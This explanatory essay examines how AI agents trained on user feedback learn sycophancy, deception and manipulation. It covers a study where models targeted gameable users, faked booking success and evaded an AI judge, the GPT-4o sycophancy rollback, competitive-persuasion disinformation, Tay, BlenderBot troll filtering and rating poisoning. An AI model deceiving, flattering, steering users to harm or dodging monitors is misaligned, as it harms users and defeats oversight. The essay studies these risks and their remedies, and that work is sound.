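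A simple example shows why so few gameable users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and each user gives +1 for the treatment they like and −1 for the other kind. The average reward is 0.96 if the model gives everyone good advice, −0.96 if it gives everyone harmful encouragement, and 1 if it gives harmful encouragement only to gameable users. If the model moves from the first behavior to the third, an operator watching the average would see a rise of only 0.04. But the reward in conversations with gameable users rises from −1 to +1, which is a strong training signal.

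### Why safety training and judges fell short

The researchers first tried mixing general safety examples into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. The examples probably included few conversations like the ones in which the model had learned to misbehave. Adding them did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Without the safety examples, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on these tests as the original model.

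They also had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and removed the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but the model could still learn from borderline conversations that the judge missed. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this subtler tactic. Stricter scoring and using the rejected conversations as negative examples each helped in some tasks, but no version worked best in every task.

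Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When a trained model reasoned privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users gameable, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such treatment. Conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which ordinary training on human feedback taught models to mislead paid human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

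The students' agent wouldn't need to infer who is easy to please, because every message carries a name and the agent has weeks of history with each person. If the agent told Ife in the shared chat that an unfinished chapter was ready, Marit might object. Only Ife would see the same message in a private reminder.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

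The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

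OpenAI did not publish the weights, but an example shows how adding a useful signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose Marit asks whether her introduction is good. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering reply scores higher overall once the thumbs-up score has more than about 29% of the weight.

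The update passed OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so this one partly measured what the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

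By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. This episode is the best evidence from a real product that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI reported no comparison in which only the ratings had changed.

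### Competing for an audience's approval

Competition between agents can harm people, just as collusion between pricing agents can harm customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write messages that beat a rival message in three tasks: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, the model wrote two messages, and an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

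One training method had the model imitate the winning messages and the reasoning behind them. The other, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The model had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared the model's messages with the original facts and flagged harmful ones. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Wins against untrained version | Harmful before | Harmful after |
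|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

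Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. One sales pitch included a made-up detail, a watch's silicone case, and a news post gave a death toll of 80 when the reported figure was "at least 78". The audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't check their claims against the facts and penalise false ones.

The largest relative increase, 188.6% for Qwen's social media posts, amounts to about three more misleading posts per hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate after the same training. Qwen's sales pitches also showed a small absolute increase, from about 9 misrepresentations to 13, if GPT-4o checked one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%.

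Some of the harms also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by facts such as age, education and income. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the relative increase in social media disinformation shrank from 71.1% to 9.2%. Election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%.

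In the study's only human test of the trained messages, participants chose the trained Llama's product description over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. But the test measured only the descriptions' appeal, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed the false claims or punished them after buying. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem because they have outside knowledge. For example, Joost would recognise an invented reading from his own sensor, but a stranger on a large forum might give it a thumbs-up.

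### Users who teach an agent badly

Some people give misleading feedback on purpose. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline within 24 hours. BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" after the bot posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) covers the apology by the company's head of research, Peter Lee.

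It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users, though people often describe it as a bot that learned racism from them. According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and many people believed that users had simply told Tay to repeat after them. If Tay only repeated text, the failure was the lack of a filter, but if it also stored the phrases and used them with other people, it had learned from the attackers.

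Meta planned for hostile users when it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the model would learn from its conversations in successive large batches. This gave the researchers time to inspect the data before each round of training.

They also developed ways to discount trolls. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained classifiers on messages that simulated users had labelled safe or unsafe. Half the users were honest, and the other half gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best method worked in three steps:

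1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.
2. Remove all the data from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
3. Remove the remaining individual labels that disagree.

Without filtering, the final classifier was wrong on 31% of test messages. Removing individual labels reduced this to 19%, and the combined method reduced it to 12%. Perfect removal of the false labels would have given 8%.

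A softer version gives each label a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the classifier assigns to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. Suppose α is 0.5 and the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.6. The label scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.4 if they average 0.2. This method had an error rate of 15%.

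Every method that judged each user as a whole failed against trolls who submitted only subtle abuse and always marked it as safe. The error rate was 21% with no filtering and 28% with the combined method. The data contained no correct labels for this kind of abuse, so the classifier had no basis for identifying the trolls' labels as wrong.

These methods also treat disagreement as a sign of bad faith. If four students like the agent's jokes and Tom doesn't, such a filter could classify Tom as a troll and remove the feedback that the group most needs. The bridging score in Community Notes, by contrast, gives extra value to agreement between people who usually disagree.

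*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) tested the filtering on feedback from real users of BlenderBot 3. About 30% of participants had hostile or toxic conversations with the bot. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings was 80.7% accurate, and removing suspect users raised this only to 82.0%. Training on paid workers' ratings instead gave 88.8% accuracy with about a quarter as many ratings.

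Trolls were therefore only part of the problem. Of the messages that users marked as nonsensical, paid workers rated 53% as good. The figure was similar in hostile conversations (48%), which suggests that many hostile users still rated the bot's messages sincerely. The retrained model, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. It was trained on both users' feedback and paid workers' ratings, so the improvement doesn't show what users' feedback could have achieved alone.

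Hostile ratings can also change what a model presents as fact. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could only write prompts and rate the answers. Training on these ratings made small open models more likely to choose false statements or insecure code. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so having many honest users may protect a model less than its operator expects. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the problem. The effect was mostly weaker when the models answered freely than when they chose between two options. The researchers retrained only open models and couldn't evaluate any safeguards that commercial systems may have.

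Communities that train their own moderation tools may face the same risk. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), Reddit moderators liked the idea of correcting a toxicity model to fit their community's language, but one warned that some communities would mark hateful comments as harmless because members agreed with them.

### Changing the people who give the reward

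Even when ratings are sincere and representative, an agent can also raise its reward by influencing what people want, so that they become easier to satisfy. The risky-choice conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues are a simple example. The simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the model learned to steer users towards the harmful choice.

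In a longer project the change could be gradual. Suppose Ife wants detailed criticism of her references, which the agent gets right half the time, but also enjoys short praise, which it can always provide. If months of praise lead her to stop asking for criticism, the agent's ratings will rise although its help has become less useful. Asking Ife whether she is satisfied won't resolve this, because she will answer according to her new preferences. A good teacher also changes what students want, so an operator can't simply forbid all influence. Somebody has to decide whether to judge the agent's help by her earlier preferences, her later ones, or those she would have after thinking about how they changed.

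An agent can also raise its average rating by driving away dissatisfied members. Suppose friendly messages earn an average of 0.4 a day from all five students. Messages that tease Tom earn only 0.2, but he leaves after three days, and the other four then give an average of 0.8. Over ten days:

Friendly messages: 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

Teasing messages: 3 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.2

An agent that considered only today's reward would choose the friendly messages, whereas one that maximised the ten-day return would learn to drive Tom out. Rewarding long-term results is a common remedy for flattery, but it can give the agent an incentive to change the group.

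The operator could keep counting Tom in the average after he leaves, with a rating of −1. The daily average would then be (4 × 0.8 − 1) / 5 = 0.44, and the teasing messages would earn 3.68 in total, less than the friendly ones. This correction works for a group with a fixed list of members. On an open forum, people leave for many reasons and potential members may never join, so the operator would need to compare similar communities with and without the agent.

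The danger from long-term rewards remains mostly theoretical for LLM agents. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training over one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve. None of the studies in this section measured whether an agent changed who stayed in a group.

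### Which remedies have real users tested?

Operators have used some safeguards on live products, while others are still proposals.

| Remedy | Evidence from real users |
|---|---|
| Discounting suspect raters | Raised the accuracy of BlenderBot 3's reward model by 1.3 percentage points |
| Delayed judgement | OpenAI announced a plan in 2025, without results |
| Limits on personalisation | No test in the studies described here |
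| Outside audits | Researchers have checked Community Notes from public data, but not for manipulation |
| Release gates | OpenAI's checks missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o; it then announced stricter ones, without results |
| Rollback | OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours |

Delayed judgement means asking people to rate an agent's help after they have seen its consequences. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the booking task, a rating at the airport would penalize the model for inventing a ticket. A late rating might not penalize it for talking someone out of the trip, because that person may never learn that the booking tool had failed. Delay also slows learning, and a late rating, like the teacher's grade, would apply to an old version of the model.

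Limiting personalisation makes it harder for a model to target gameable users. In the example with 2% gameable users, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would earn an average of −0.96 for harmful encouragement and 0.96 for good advice, so training would favour the advice. But hiding a stored profile won't remove the many clues users give about themselves in ordinary messages. The students' agent would also lose useful knowledge, such as Tom's dislike of reminders. OpenAI planned to add personalisation features that give users more control. Settings that users choose are less risky than habits the model learns from their ratings, though users can still ask for flattery.

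An outside auditor needs more than a standard benchmark. The manipulative model in Williams and colleagues' study passed public tests because the tests contained no conversations like the ones it was trained on. An auditor with access to such conversations could send the same request from users with different backgrounds and compare the answers. Community Notes data are public, but an audit of a private group chat would require the members' consent or a way to remove identifying details.

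Release gates are tests that a new version must pass before everyone gets it. They help only if they measure something the reward misses and if the organisation acts on the result. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing and give direct feedback. For an agent in a forum, a gate could include questions for people who have stopped reacting to it, since ratings alone leave them out.

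A rollback limits how long a bad version stays in use, but it can't undo advice that somebody has already followed. If the agent has a memory, its notes also need to be rolled back, or the restored version will keep using what the faulty one wrote down. In the students' chat, the restored version might also pick up the faulty one's style from messages that are still there.
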